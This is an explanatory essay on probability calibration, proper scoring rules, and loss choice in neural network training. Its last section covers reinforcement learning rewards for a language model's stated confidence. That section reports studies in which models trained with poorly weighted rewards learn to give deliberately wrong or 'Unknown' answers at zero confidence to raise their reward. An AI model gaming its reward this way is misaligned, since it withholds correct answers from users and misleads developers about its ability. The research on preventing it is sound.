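With two outcomes, there is only one probability to check. With more, Silva Filho and colleagues distinguish three definitions, which people often confuse.

*Confidence calibration* concerns only the top answer. Among cases where the highest probability is 0.5, the top answer should be right half the time. Suppose that for each of 100 matches a model forecasts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for a home win, a draw and an away win, and the results are 50 home wins, 10 draws and 40 away wins. The model passes this test, although it greatly overestimates draws.

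*Classwise calibration* applies to each outcome separately. Among all cases where the forecast probability of a draw is 0.3, 30% should be draws, and the same must hold for every outcome and every probability. *Multiclass calibration* applies to the whole forecast. Among all cases where the forecast is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three outcomes should occur in those proportions. Multiclass calibration implies the other two kinds of calibration, but neither of them implies it.

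Classwise calibration doesn't even guarantee confidence calibration, as the survey shows with forty cases in four groups of ten.

| Forecast | Times each outcome happened |
|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 2, 4 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 3, 4, 3 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 5, 5, 0 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2, 7, 1 |

The first outcome has a predicted probability of 0.4 in the second and third groups, which matches its frequency of 8 times in 20. Every other predicted probability for a single outcome also matches its frequency. But 0.4 is the highest predicted probability in the first and second groups, where the outcome predicted as most likely happens only 7 times in 20.

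A loss that is additive over outcomes can be split into calibration and refinement in two ways, which can give different results. The Brier loss for these forty cases is 0.585. Grouping the cases by their whole forecast gives a calibration part of 0.02. Splitting each outcome's loss separately, with the cases grouped by the forecast probability of that outcome, gives a calibration part of zero, so all 0.585 is refinement. A calibration figure for several outcomes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which split was used.

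The whole-forecast definition is the hardest to test. Networks rarely output the same probability twice, so people group similar forecasts into bins. Bins that are too wide hide errors, but narrowing them too far leaves too few cases in each to estimate a frequency. This shortage is worse for whole forecasts over many outcomes. A common shortcut is to correct each outcome's probability separately and rescale the results to sum to 1, but the rescaled forecast may not be calibrated in the multiclass sense.

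### Can calibration justify a choice of loss?

The split follows from propriety. In *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, Pettigrew tried to argue in the other direction, from the value of calibration to a choice of loss. Anyone who relies on the dominance argument for coherent probabilities needs a reason to exclude absolute loss, because the argument fails under that loss.

Pettigrew's version groups the events within one forecast instead of cases over time. Take all the events to which a person gives the same probability, and replace that probability with the proportion of them that are true. Doing this for every probability gives the forecast's *calibrated counterpart*. Pettigrew's axiom, called Decomposition, concerns the distance D from the truth values v to a forecast q with counterpart q*. It requires positive numbers α and β such that, for every forecast,

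D(v, q) = αD(q*, q) + βD(v, q*)

Suppose someone gives probability 0 to each of three exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen. The counterpart of this forecast gives each outcome 1/3. Under Brier loss, the distance is 1 from the forecast to the truth, 1/3 from the forecast to its counterpart, and 2/3 from the counterpart to the truth, so the axiom holds with both weights equal to 1. Under absolute loss, these distances are 1, 1 and 4/3. A forecast of 1/3 for each outcome is its own counterpart, so β must be 1, and α would then have to be −1/3, which violates the axiom.

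In a blog post, *How should we measure accuracy in epistemology* (2014), Pettigrew reports that the decomposition equation with both weights equal to 1 narrows the candidates to the additive Bregman divergences, the distances behind additive, strictly proper losses. These include the distances for binary log loss and the enhanced log rule, so singling out Brier loss requires a further axiom, the symmetry requirement mentioned earlier.

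The axiom also requires a loss to treat events alike. Suppose squared loss has a weight of 2 on rain and 1 on no rain, and someone gives both a probability of 0.6. The counterpart gives both 0.5. The two parts are 0.03 and 0.75, which add up to 0.78, but the actual loss is 0.68 if it rains and 0.88 if it doesn't. The within-forecast split fails here even though the loss is additive and strictly proper. The split over many cases still works. *Decomposing Bregman divergences* (2020), another of Pettigrew's posts, shows that additivity isn't essential, since a special case of the within-forecast split also holds for a logsumexp divergence that weights events equally.

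#### Levinstein's objections

Levinstein, in *Accuracy Uncomposed* (2017), accepts the mathematics but argues that a theory of accuracy should explain the value of calibration, so it can't take that value as a premise.

One objection is that calibrated counterparts are often a strange standard of comparison. Suppose it rains on 600 of 1,000 days. A forecaster who says 0.6 every day is perfectly calibrated, so the whole loss counts as refinement loss. Another forecaster says a slightly different number each day, always very close to 0.6. Each probability applies to only one event, so the calibrated counterpart matches the truth exactly, and the whole loss counts as miscalibration even though the forecasts are nearly the same. Levinstein also imagines someone who gives 0.7 to every proposition in two equally large sets, one about the weather in Bristol and one about toadstools. If 90% of the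 first set and 50% of the second are true, this person is perfectly calibrated overall but unreliable on both subjects.

Levinstein also finds that Decomposition conflicts with Pettigrew's case for additivity, which treats a person's beliefs as separate items rather than as parts of a whole. Whether a probability is calibrated depends on which other events the person gives the same probability. Accuracy arguments were supposed to derive requirements on the whole set of beliefs, such as coherence, from the accuracy of each belief, but Decomposition assumes a requirement of that kind.

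The last objection starts from Pettigrew's view that accuracy is the only basic epistemic good. If calibration is also good in itself, accuracy is not the only one. If calibration is good only as a by-product of accuracy, that is puzzling, because calibration isn't truth-directed, meaning that moving probabilities closer to the truth can make them less calibrated. When it rains, probabilities of 0.99 for rain and 0.01 for no rain are almost perfectly accurate but miscalibrated in Pettigrew's sense, while 0.5 for each is perfectly calibrated. DeGroot and Fienberg's theorem explains how a good loss can still reward calibration, but it assumes strict propriety, which Pettigrew was trying to establish.

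#### A weaker premise

Williams and Pettigrew (2023), in *Consequences of Calibration*, replace Decomposition with the narrower condition mentioned earlier, that when all events get the same probability, the best one is the proportion that are true. They call it the Calibration Test. If k of m events are true and all have probability q, the total loss is

k s(q, 1) + (m − k) s(q, 0)

where s is the loss for one event. This is m times the expected loss of someone whose probability is k/m. The test therefore makes the honest report best for every fraction, and continuity extends the result to all other probabilities.

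Under the test, 0.5 and 0.5 are not better than 0.99 and 0.01, so it avoids the conflict with truth-directedness. It also avoids the problem about melodies, because each probability can be checked against k/m without looking at the others. Williams and Pettigrew reply to the objection about value that calibration can be the basic good and accuracy can follow from it. They generalize the test to people who sort events into groups and give one probability to each group. If every event has its own group, the best probabilities are the truth values.

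This is a real improvement, but not a full explanation. Absolute loss fails the test, and someone who accepts absolute loss as a measure of accuracy has no reason to accept the test. The premise is much easier to defend in training, because people will use the model's outputs as probabilities.

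## Choosing among strictly proper losses in training

With unlimited data and a model able to represent the true frequencies, every strictly proper loss leads to the same probabilities. Real training has neither, so the choice of loss affects how quickly the model learns and which errors remain after training. Most of the evidence concerns log loss and Brier loss.

### Which errors cost most

A proper loss for one event is a mixture of losses from yes-or-no decisions, with a weight w(t) on each decision threshold t. If the true probability is p and the report q is close to it, the excess expected loss is approximately

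½ w(p)(q − p)²

The weight is constant for squared loss, so an error of 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the expected loss whether the true probability is 0.5 or 0.02. For log loss the weight is 1/(t(1 − t)). Reporting 0.49 when the true probability is 0.5 adds 0.0002, while reporting 0.01 when it is 0.02 adds 0.0039, about twenty times as much.

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, interprets the weights as describing the decisions a person expects to face. For example, if taking an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 2 and leaving it at home on a wet day incurs a loss of 3, the threshold probability of rain is 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4 and the stakes are 2 + 3 = 5. The weight at 0.4 is the probability density of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the expected stakes of such a decision.

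On this reading, squared loss suits someone who will be offered a bet that pays $2 if the event happens, at a price drawn uniformly at random between $0 and $2. Every threshold is then equally likely, and the stakes are always the same. Log loss suits someone whose important decisions have thresholds near 0 or 1, and spherical loss suits someone who mostly needs to know whether the probability is above or below 0.5. The table gives each weight as a multiple of its value at 0.5.

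| Threshold | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 25 | 0.36 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 250 | 0.35 |

Real decisions rarely match any of these weightings exactly. In Levinstein's example, the amount of insurance worth buying against a house fire depends heavily on whether the fire's probability is 0.01 or 0.0001, so log loss is roughly right in that range. But nobody would act differently on a probability of one in a million than on one in ten million, and log loss keeps increasing the weight as the probability approaches zero. Most decisions about rain have thresholds in the middle of the probability range, so spherical loss fits them better. When a loss is a sum over events, each event can have its own weights.

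The weights affect training when a model can't fit all the frequencies at once and has to trade an error in one place for an error in another. Suppose an event happens in 2% of one group and 62% of an equally large second group, but the model's second forecast is always 0.5 above its first. Squared loss splits the error evenly, giving forecasts of 0.07 and 0.57. Log loss gives about 0.031 and 0.531, which fits the rare event closely but leaves a larger error in the second group. If the model instead had to give both groups the same probability, the choice of loss wouldn't matter, because the best shared probability is their overall frequency under any proper loss.

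#### Deriving the weights from a task

If we know in advance how the probabilities will be used, we can choose the weights to match. *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks* (Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2026) does this for a method that estimates a treatment's effect from records of patients who were not randomly assigned to treatment. The method counts each treated patient 1/q times, where q is the model's probability that such a patient would be treated, and each untreated patient 1/(1 − q) times. A treated patient whose true probability of treatment was 0.02 should count 50 times. If the model outputs 0.01, that patient counts 100 times, so a small error in q can badly distort the estimate.

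They derive an upper limit on the squared error of the final estimate, find how sharply it curves around the true probability p, and use the curvature as the weight:

w(p) = 2/p² + 2/(1 − p)² + 2/p³ + 2/(1 − p)³

This is about 42,000 times as large at 0.01 as at 0.5, versus 25 times for log loss. They report that the resulting loss consistently beat standard methods on benchmarks for this problem. However, the loss matches the task only for small errors in the probabilities, so the match guarantees little when errors are large.

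*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives conditions under which training with log loss produces forecasts at least as useful as training with Brier loss for any decision. The argument relies on log loss having the greater weight at every threshold (at least 4, compared with 2 for Brier loss) while the cost of learning stays fixed. As the paper acknowledges, rescaling a loss can overturn this comparison. Tripling Brier loss leaves its optimal forecasts unchanged but raises its weight to 6, which is more than log loss has around 0.5. The result is therefore a weak reason to favor log loss in general.

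### Gradients through a softmax

Training adjusts a network according to the *gradient*, the rate at which the loss changes as each raw score, or logit, rises. A negative gradient means that raising the logit would reduce the loss, and a gradient of larger magnitude produces a larger adjustment.

The log loss of a softmax forecast is

−ln pₖ = −zₖ + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where k is the outcome that happened. Differentiating with respect to zᵢ gives

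pᵢ − yᵢ

The gradient is simply the error on that outcome. For Brier loss, we also need the effect of one logit on every probability. Raising zᵢ changes pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and each other pⱼ at the rate −pᵢpⱼ. Applying the chain rule to Σⱼ(pⱼ − yⱼ)² gives

2pᵢ[(pᵢ − yᵢ) − Σⱼ pⱼ(pⱼ − yⱼ)]

The factor pᵢ in front makes the gradient vanish as pᵢ approaches zero, even if outcome i happened. With two outcomes and probability p on the true one, the gradients on the true outcome's logit are −(1 − p) for log loss and −4p(1 − p)² for Brier loss.

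| Probability of the true outcome | Log loss | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.04 |
| 0.1 | −0.90 | −0.32 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | −0.04 |

Log loss always produces a larger correction for a worse forecast. The correction under Brier loss is largest when the forecast gives the true outcome a probability of 1/3 and shrinks as that probability falls further, so a confidently wrong forecast produces almost no correction.

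The difference comes from the threshold weight w(p). For one event, the loss changes with the probability at the rate w(p)(p − y), and the probability changes with the logit at the rate p(1 − p). Log loss has the weight 1/(p(1 − p)), which cancels the second factor and leaves a gradient of p − y. Plaud and colleagues use a more general result, that every strictly proper loss with a smooth weight has a matching output function, called its *canonical* mapping, under which the gradient is also p − y and the loss is a convex function of the raw score. This mapping is the sigmoid for log loss and a straight line for squared loss, though the line's output can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Slow learning from confident errors therefore comes from combining Brier loss with a sigmoid or softmax, not from Brier loss alone.

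The problem gets worse with more outcomes. An untrained language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives each token a probability of about 1/32,000. The gradient on the correct token's logit is then almost −1 under log loss and about −0.00006 under Brier loss. This supports the suggestion by Shao and colleagues that log loss had an early advantage in text generation because its gradients were larger.

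Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, analyze the effect on learning speed in a simplified setting. Each class has its own typical input, these inputs are at right angles to one another, and a softmax model starts with uniform probabilities. Without noise, the probability p that the model gives to the correct class grows at a rate proportional to

f p(1 − p)²

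under log loss, where f is the frequency of the class. Under squared loss the rate has an additional factor of p(1 − p). Solving both equations for 1,000 classes shows how much this matters. The correct class reaches a probability of one half after about 7.9/f units of time under log loss and 510/f under Brier loss, which is 65 times as long. The end of training is slower too. The remaining gap between p and 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/t under log loss but only 1/√t under squared loss, so halving it takes twice the time in one case and four times in the other.

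A higher learning rate can make up some of this difference. But a rate suited to the tiny gradients at the start may be too high once the probabilities reach the middle of the range, where the gradients are thousands of times larger.

In both cases the time is proportional to 1/f, so a model learns common classes first and rare ones last. Tsiolis and colleagues checked this for log loss by training a softmax on features of ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes, resampled to make some classes much rarer than others. The model learned rare classes later, as predicted, but a class with a tenth of the frequency took about 15 times as long instead of the 10 times implied by the theory.

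### Wrong labels and rare events

A small gradient is useful when a confident forecast is right and the label is wrong. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 and an annotator has mislabeled the photograph as "cat". Under log loss, the gradient for this example is about twice as large as for one where the network is undecided at 0.5. Under Brier loss, it is less than a tenth as large.

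For examples that look identical to the network, the choice of loss doesn't change the best prediction. If 1% of them have the wrong label, the gradients from the correct and incorrect labels cancel at a prediction of 0.99 under both losses, because both are proper. The losses differ in how strongly a surprising example influences the network's weights relative to examples of other kinds.

Both log loss and squared loss penalize a wrong label the same way they penalize a rare event that really happened. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to models that make fast decisions, notes that a forecast of 0.99 for an event that doesn't happen has a log loss of 4.6 but a squared loss of only 0.98. It recommends log loss where false confidence would be catastrophic. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), which describes a model of this kind, treats the larger penalty as a drawback,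 because a few confident errors can dominate the total, and trains on a weighted average of the two losses. An average of strictly proper losses is strictly proper. With an equal mix, the gradient with respect to the logit would be about −0.5 when the true outcome has probability 0.01, so the model would still learn from confident errors. The loss from a single error would still have no upper limit, because the log term has none.

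Sarkar tested whether losses with an upper limit work well when training labels are wrong, as people sometimes expect. The data were 1,797 small images of handwritten digits, with 40% of the training labels replaced by a different digit chosen at random. Sarkar trained five networks with each loss and tested them against correct labels. Below, *quadratic* is a strictly proper loss that resembles Brier loss but weights errors differently by class, and *generalized cross-entropy* is a compromise between log loss and absolute loss.

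| Training loss | Accuracy | Brier loss on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.915 | 0.316 |
| Quadratic | 0.921 | 0.279 |
| Absolute | 0.926 | 0.112 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 0.934 | 0.101 |

The quadratic loss is bounded but did little better than log loss. Absolute loss, although improper, gave a much lower Brier loss on the test images.

Propriety explains much of this result. In the altered training data, an image that is plainly a 7 has the label "7" only 60% of the time, so the honest forecast is 0.6 for 7 and about 0.044 for each other digit. A network that learned these frequencies perfectly would always pick the right digit but would still have a Brier loss of 0.178 on correctly labeled images. Absolute loss rewards exaggerating 0.6 toward 1, which happens to offset the label errors here, but it would also reward exaggerating a 0.6 that reflected a truly ambiguous image.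 Training with a strictly proper loss estimates the frequencies of the labels in the training data. If those differ from the true frequencies, correcting the difference requires something other than the loss, such as an estimate of how often each label is wrong.

Class imbalance raises a similar issue. In another of Sarkar's tests, the most common of ten classes had 30 times as many training examples as the rarest, but the test set was balanced. Networks trained with log loss and the quadratic loss both had an average accuracy per class of about 0.16, where guessing would give 0.10. Methods that adjust the logits for the training frequencies of the classes reached 0.63. Probabilities that were correct for the training data were wrong for the test data, and switching between strictly proper losses couldn't fix that. The comparison is also weak evidence about which proper loss handles rare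 classes better, because both produced nearly uniform forecasts.

### How much data and computation each loss needs

When the model is correct, log loss usually makes the most efficient use of a large sample, because training with it is maximum likelihood estimation. Under regularity conditions, no well-behaved estimator has lower variance in large samples.

The reason is again the threshold weights. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), and the weight in log loss is the reciprocal of this variance, so log loss gives the most weight to the observations that vary least. For example, the rigid model from earlier, whose second forecast is always 0.5 above its first, would be correct if the true probabilities were 0.02 and 0.52. The observed frequency would then be a much more precise estimate of the true probability in the first group than in the second. Squared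 loss gives both groups equal influence, so it would need about 3.7 times as many examples as log loss to reach the same precision.

This advantage depends on the model being correct. It also disappears for a model with no such constraint, because minimizing any strictly proper loss then sets each group's predicted probability to its observed frequency. Large networks are neither tightly constrained nor exactly correct, so we can't predict from the theory which loss will do better on a given dataset.

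Computing cost is seldom a reason to choose between log and Brier loss for a classifier, because a softmax calculates all the probabilities anyway.

### Controlled comparisons

Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, trained ResNet-50 and VGG-19 image classifiers from scratch on three datasets, with 2,000 or 5,000 labeled examples. They kept the architecture, optimizer and image alterations the same for every loss. Each result is an average over five runs.

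Training with Brier loss gave higher accuracy than training with log loss in seven of the twelve combinations and lower accuracy in the other five. Its average advantage was only 0.2 percentage points. The largest gap was 37.7% against 35.6%, for VGG-19 on 5,000 images from a 100-class dataset, but accuracy varied by about as much across the log-loss runs in that case.

They also measured *expected calibration error* for ResNet-50. This is the average difference between a network's confidence in its top answer and how often such answers are right, with answers grouped by similar confidence. Brier loss had the lower error in all six cases, but by less than one percentage point each time. With 2,000 images from the 100-class dataset, calibration was poor with both losses, with errors of 27.6% for Brier loss and 28.3% for log loss.

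Zhan and colleagues designed the experiment to test a new loss, which did better than either. For an example with label k, it is

−ln(pₖ / Sₖ)

where Sₖ is the sum of the probabilities that the network gives to label k across all the examples in the current training batch. Raising the probability of "dog" on every photograph by the same factor leaves this loss unchanged, so a network gains only by giving "dog" more probability on dogs than on other things. The loss of one forecast depends on the forecasts for other examples, which puts it outside the usual definition of a scoring rule. They extend the definition and prove that the loss is strictly proper with unlimited data, provided that no label's probability is always a fixed weighted combination of the others'.

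The new loss had the highest accuracy in all twelve cases. Its largest gain was for VGG-19 trained on 2,000 images from the 100-class dataset, where accuracy rose from 14.9% with log loss to 24.4%. The effect is much larger than the difference between log and Brier loss, but so far the evidence comes from the loss's designers and from small training sets.

On the digit images with correct labels, Sarkar found the opposite order for calibration. Networks trained with log loss had an expected calibration error of 0.038 and a log loss of 0.136 on test images, compared with 0.055 and 0.148 for networks trained with Brier loss. *Temperature scaling*, which divides all the logits by a single number fitted on separate examples, nearly removed these differences. The calibration errors fell to 0.021 and 0.023, and the log losses to 0.124 and 0.125. Sarkar also chose which version of each network to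 keep by its log loss on separate examples, which may have helped the networks trained with that loss.

*Forecasting NCAA Basketball Outcomes with Deep Learning* (2025) compares the two losses by training two kinds of network on a yes-or-no problem, predicting the winners of college basketball games.

| Network and training loss | Accuracy | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, log | 73.3% | 0.1617 |
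| LSTM, Brier | 72.8% | 0.1589 |
| Transformer, log | 73.6% | 0.1638 |
| Transformer, Brier | 73.0% | 0.1609 |

In both networks, training with Brier loss lowered the test Brier loss and slightly reduced accuracy. The paper concludes that Brier loss is better for calibration. But a lower Brier loss can also come from better refinement, and these figures don't separate the two. The improvement may also have occurred just because the networks were trained on the measure used to test them, as with the text generators of Shao and colleagues.

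Most of these comparisons used the same learning rate for every loss. Log and Brier loss produce gradients of very different sizes, so one can come out ahead only because the shared rate suits it better. The gaps between the losses are small enough that tuning the rate separately for each could easily reverse their order.

### Conditions that favor each loss

Log loss is the better starting point for a network trained from scratch with a softmax, especially with many classes, because its gradient stays large when the network is confidently wrong. It also suits uses where the difference between 0.01 and 0.001 matters, if the labels are reliable enough. If one label in a hundred is wrong, a network that learns the label probabilities perfectly will never report less than about 0.01 for an event, however rare the event is.

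Brier loss makes more sense than log loss when people will act on the probabilities at thresholds spread across the middle of the range, or when a few confident errors would otherwise dominate training. It is easier to use once the network gives the right answers reasonable probabilities, because the gradients are no longer tiny. Starting with log loss and switching to Brier loss later, as Shao and colleagues did, avoids the slow start that these tiny gradients cause.

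When someone knows exactly how the probabilities will be used and which errors do the most damage, a loss with weights derived from that use has a stronger justification than log loss or Brier loss. Training with it also requires its canonical output function, or at least a check that its gradients don't vanish or explode. For a general-purpose classifier, the experiments give little reason to replace log loss, and fitting a temperature on separate examples is likely to improve the probabilities more than changing to Brier loss.

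## Rewarding stated confidence in reinforcement learning

The confidence a language model states in its text doesn't come directly from a softmax or sigmoid, so developers can't train it by differentiating a loss in the usual way. They use reinforcement learning instead. The model writes several responses to each question, a program gives each response a number called the *reward*, and training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. Higher rewards are better, so the program subtracts a loss when it computes the reward.

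For questions with checkable answers, the standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p whatever confidence q the model states. When p is 0.5, stating 0.99 earns as much as stating 0.5. Like zero-one loss, this reward is proper but not strictly proper. It also encourages guessing, because "I don't know" earns the same 0 as a wrong answer.

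In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with this reward and then prompted it for its confidence, q, in each answer. It answered 63% of the test questions correctly. Its squared loss, (q − y)² with y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, averaged 0.37, the same as if q had been 1 for every answer.

### Correctness minus squared loss

Their alternative, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), subtracts the squared loss from the reward for correctness:

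y − (q − y)²

A right answer earns 1 if the model states full confidence and 0 if it states none. A wrong answer earns −1 with full confidence and 0 with none. The expected squared loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

Whatever answer the model gives, it maximizes its expected reward by honestly stating p, the probability that the answer is right. That expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With honest confidence, an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, and one with a 0.3 chance has an expected reward of 0.09.

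The correctness term is needed because the model states its confidence in an answer that it also chooses. Without that term, a model that reports its true probability p of being correct earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.24 when p is 0.6. It could instead write nonsense and state a confidence of 0, which earns 0, the highest possible reward. A proper loss is enough when a model forecasts a question set by someone else, because the model can't choose the event.

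How large does the correctness term have to be? Give a right answer a bonus of λ and subtract any smooth proper loss L(q, y). The honest expected reward is then λp − H(p), where H(p) is the expected loss of an honest report. The slope of H at p is L(p, 1) − L(p, 0), so the reward changes with p at the rate

λ + L(p, 0) − L(p, 1)

This is the gap between what a right answer and a wrong answer earn when the model states confidence p for both. Better answers therefore never lower the expected reward if, at every confidence, being right earns at least as much as being wrong. For squared loss, L(p, 1) − L(p, 0) is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so RLCR's bonus of 1 is just large enough. (The derivative in the printed proof by Damani and colleagues has a sign error, but the condition they reach is correct.)

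### Why log loss fails in the same role

Replacing squared loss with log loss at equal weight gives an honest expected reward of

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The table compares it with RLCR's reward and with a version that doubles the squared loss.

| Chance of being right | Correctness minus squared loss | Correctness minus twice squared loss | Correctness minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
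| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With log loss, an answer with probability p = 0.5 of being right earns −0.19 on average if the model states its confidence honestly. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with a confidence of 0, earns 0, so the wrong answer is the better choice until p reaches about 0.65. With twice the squared loss, the wrong answer is better until p reaches 0.5.

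Log loss is still strictly proper in this role, because stating honest confidence maximizes the expected reward for any given answer. But the reward can favor giving a wrong answer over a right one. With a bonus of 1 for correctness and a stated confidence of 0.1, a right answer earns 1 + ln 0.1 = −1.30, while a wrong one earns ln 0.9 = −0.11. No fixed bonus can prevent this at every confidence, because log loss has no upper limit. A practical fix is to restrict stated confidence to between 0.01 and 0.99 and raise the bonus to at least ln 99, or about 4.6.

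Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong, and state a confidence of 0. The model trained with squared loss predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, while the one trained with log loss answered −1 almost every time and got none right.

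### RLCR in experiments

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answer. In each response, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence in the answer.

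They tested the result on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. In the table, calibration error means expected calibration error.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Squared loss | Calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | Squared loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
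| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness, plus a second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point and removed nearly all the calibration error. Most of that improvement came from lowering overall confidence. A model with 62.1% accuracy that gave a confidence of 0.62 for every answer would have a squared loss of about 0.24, so only the further drop from 0.24 to 0.21 reflects an ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR's calibration error was still large, at 0.21.

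The second model in the table was as big as the first, and Damani and colleagues trained it with log loss to predict whether the first model's answers were right. It did almost as well as RLCR on HotpotQA but worse on the other datasets, and this approach requires running two models.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyze its doubts reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis, which shortened its responses from 249 tokens to 113.

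Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave a similar result on mathematics tests. Accuracy was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% with the correctness reward, while RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The second model predicted correctness slightly better than RLCR on these tests, with a squared loss of 0.15 against 0.17. On HotpotQA, RLCR also reduced the calibration error of two other open models, from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

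RLCR scores one answer at a time, so its reward doesn't directly compare a model's confidences in rival answers. If those confidences are honest, they should still sum to at most 1 when the answers are mutually exclusive. Damani and colleagues checked this by sampling many responses to the same question. The sums clustered around 1 on HotpotQA. They often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar questions, though by less than after training for correctness alone.

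### Which rewards keep a model answering

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, allow the bonus for a right answer to depend on the stated confidence as well. A right answer earns f(q) and a wrong one g(q), where f and g are smooth. They prove that a reward favors both honest confidence and the best available answer, with ties allowed, exactly when some weight w(q) that is never negative satisfies

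f′(q) = (1 − q)w(q) and g′(q) = −q w(q)

and f is at least as large as g as q approaches 0. The two equations are Schervish's threshold weights with the signs reversed for a reward. They imply that f − g grows at the rate w(q), so if being right pays at least as much as being wrong at the lowest confidence, it does so at every other confidence too.

They also show that these rewards are equivalent, up to constants, to average scores over quizzes of a kind proposed by Adam Kalai and colleagues. In a quiz with threshold t, a right answer scores 1, no answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). At t = 0.75, a wrong answer scores −3. Answering is worthwhile when p exceeds t, so stating a confidence of q amounts to answering every quiz with a threshold below q. If all thresholds are equally likely, a right answer averages q and a wrong one averages q + ln(1 − q). Tan and colleagues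 call this reward the Brier–log hybrid. If lower thresholds are more common, with density 2(1 − t), the average is RLCR's reward.

Tan and colleagues trained three small open models with a range of rewards. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, the model they tested most widely, on HotpotQA and on the easier part of DeepMath-103K, a set of hard mathematics problems. Each HotpotQA question has two paragraphs removed at random, which makes it harder when those paragraphs are the relevant ones.

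| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Minus squared loss, no correctness term | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus squared loss (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice squared loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
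| Correctness minus 0.19 × log loss | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |
| Brier–log hybrid | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 33.1% |

Accuracy was almost zero on every dataset when the reward had no correctness term, including when it was log loss alone. The two rewards with too small a correctness term reduced accuracy proportionally most on the hardest HotpotQA questions, where an honest answer was least likely to be rewarded. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The model could solve 95% of the easy problems in BigMath, a different mathematics dataset, and the same two rewards barely affected its accuracy on them.

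These results match the theory better than those of an earlier test by Damani and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA with correctness minus log loss and saw no collapse. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. Their test questions all included both key paragraphs, so the test would not have revealed much selective refusal on harder questions. Model size may also matter, and neither group can yet predict when a model will learn to increase its reward by answering wrongly.

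Reducing the weight on log loss to 0.19 avoided the problem in practice, although the reward still fails the condition at confidences below 1/203. With that weight, an answer that is certain to be wrong has a higher expected reward than the best alternative only when that alternative has less than about a 1.3% chance of being right.

The hybrid reward meets the condition at every confidence, but that doesn't guarantee that training will reach the right optimum. It lowered accuracy by 20 points on the easier DeepMath problems, possibly because it rises little as the model improves on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.1 to the expected reward if only correctness is rewarded, 0.03 under RLCR and about 0.016 under the hybrid.

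Training can also avoid the collapse without a correctness term. Damani and colleagues gave a model already trained for correctness a reward of minus the squared loss. When they applied the reward to the whole response, accuracy fell to zero. When they applied it only to the analysis and the confidence, not the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and calibration error was 0.08. But the squared loss was 0.24, no better than the loss from stating 0.62 every time.

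#### Leaning toward caution or boldness

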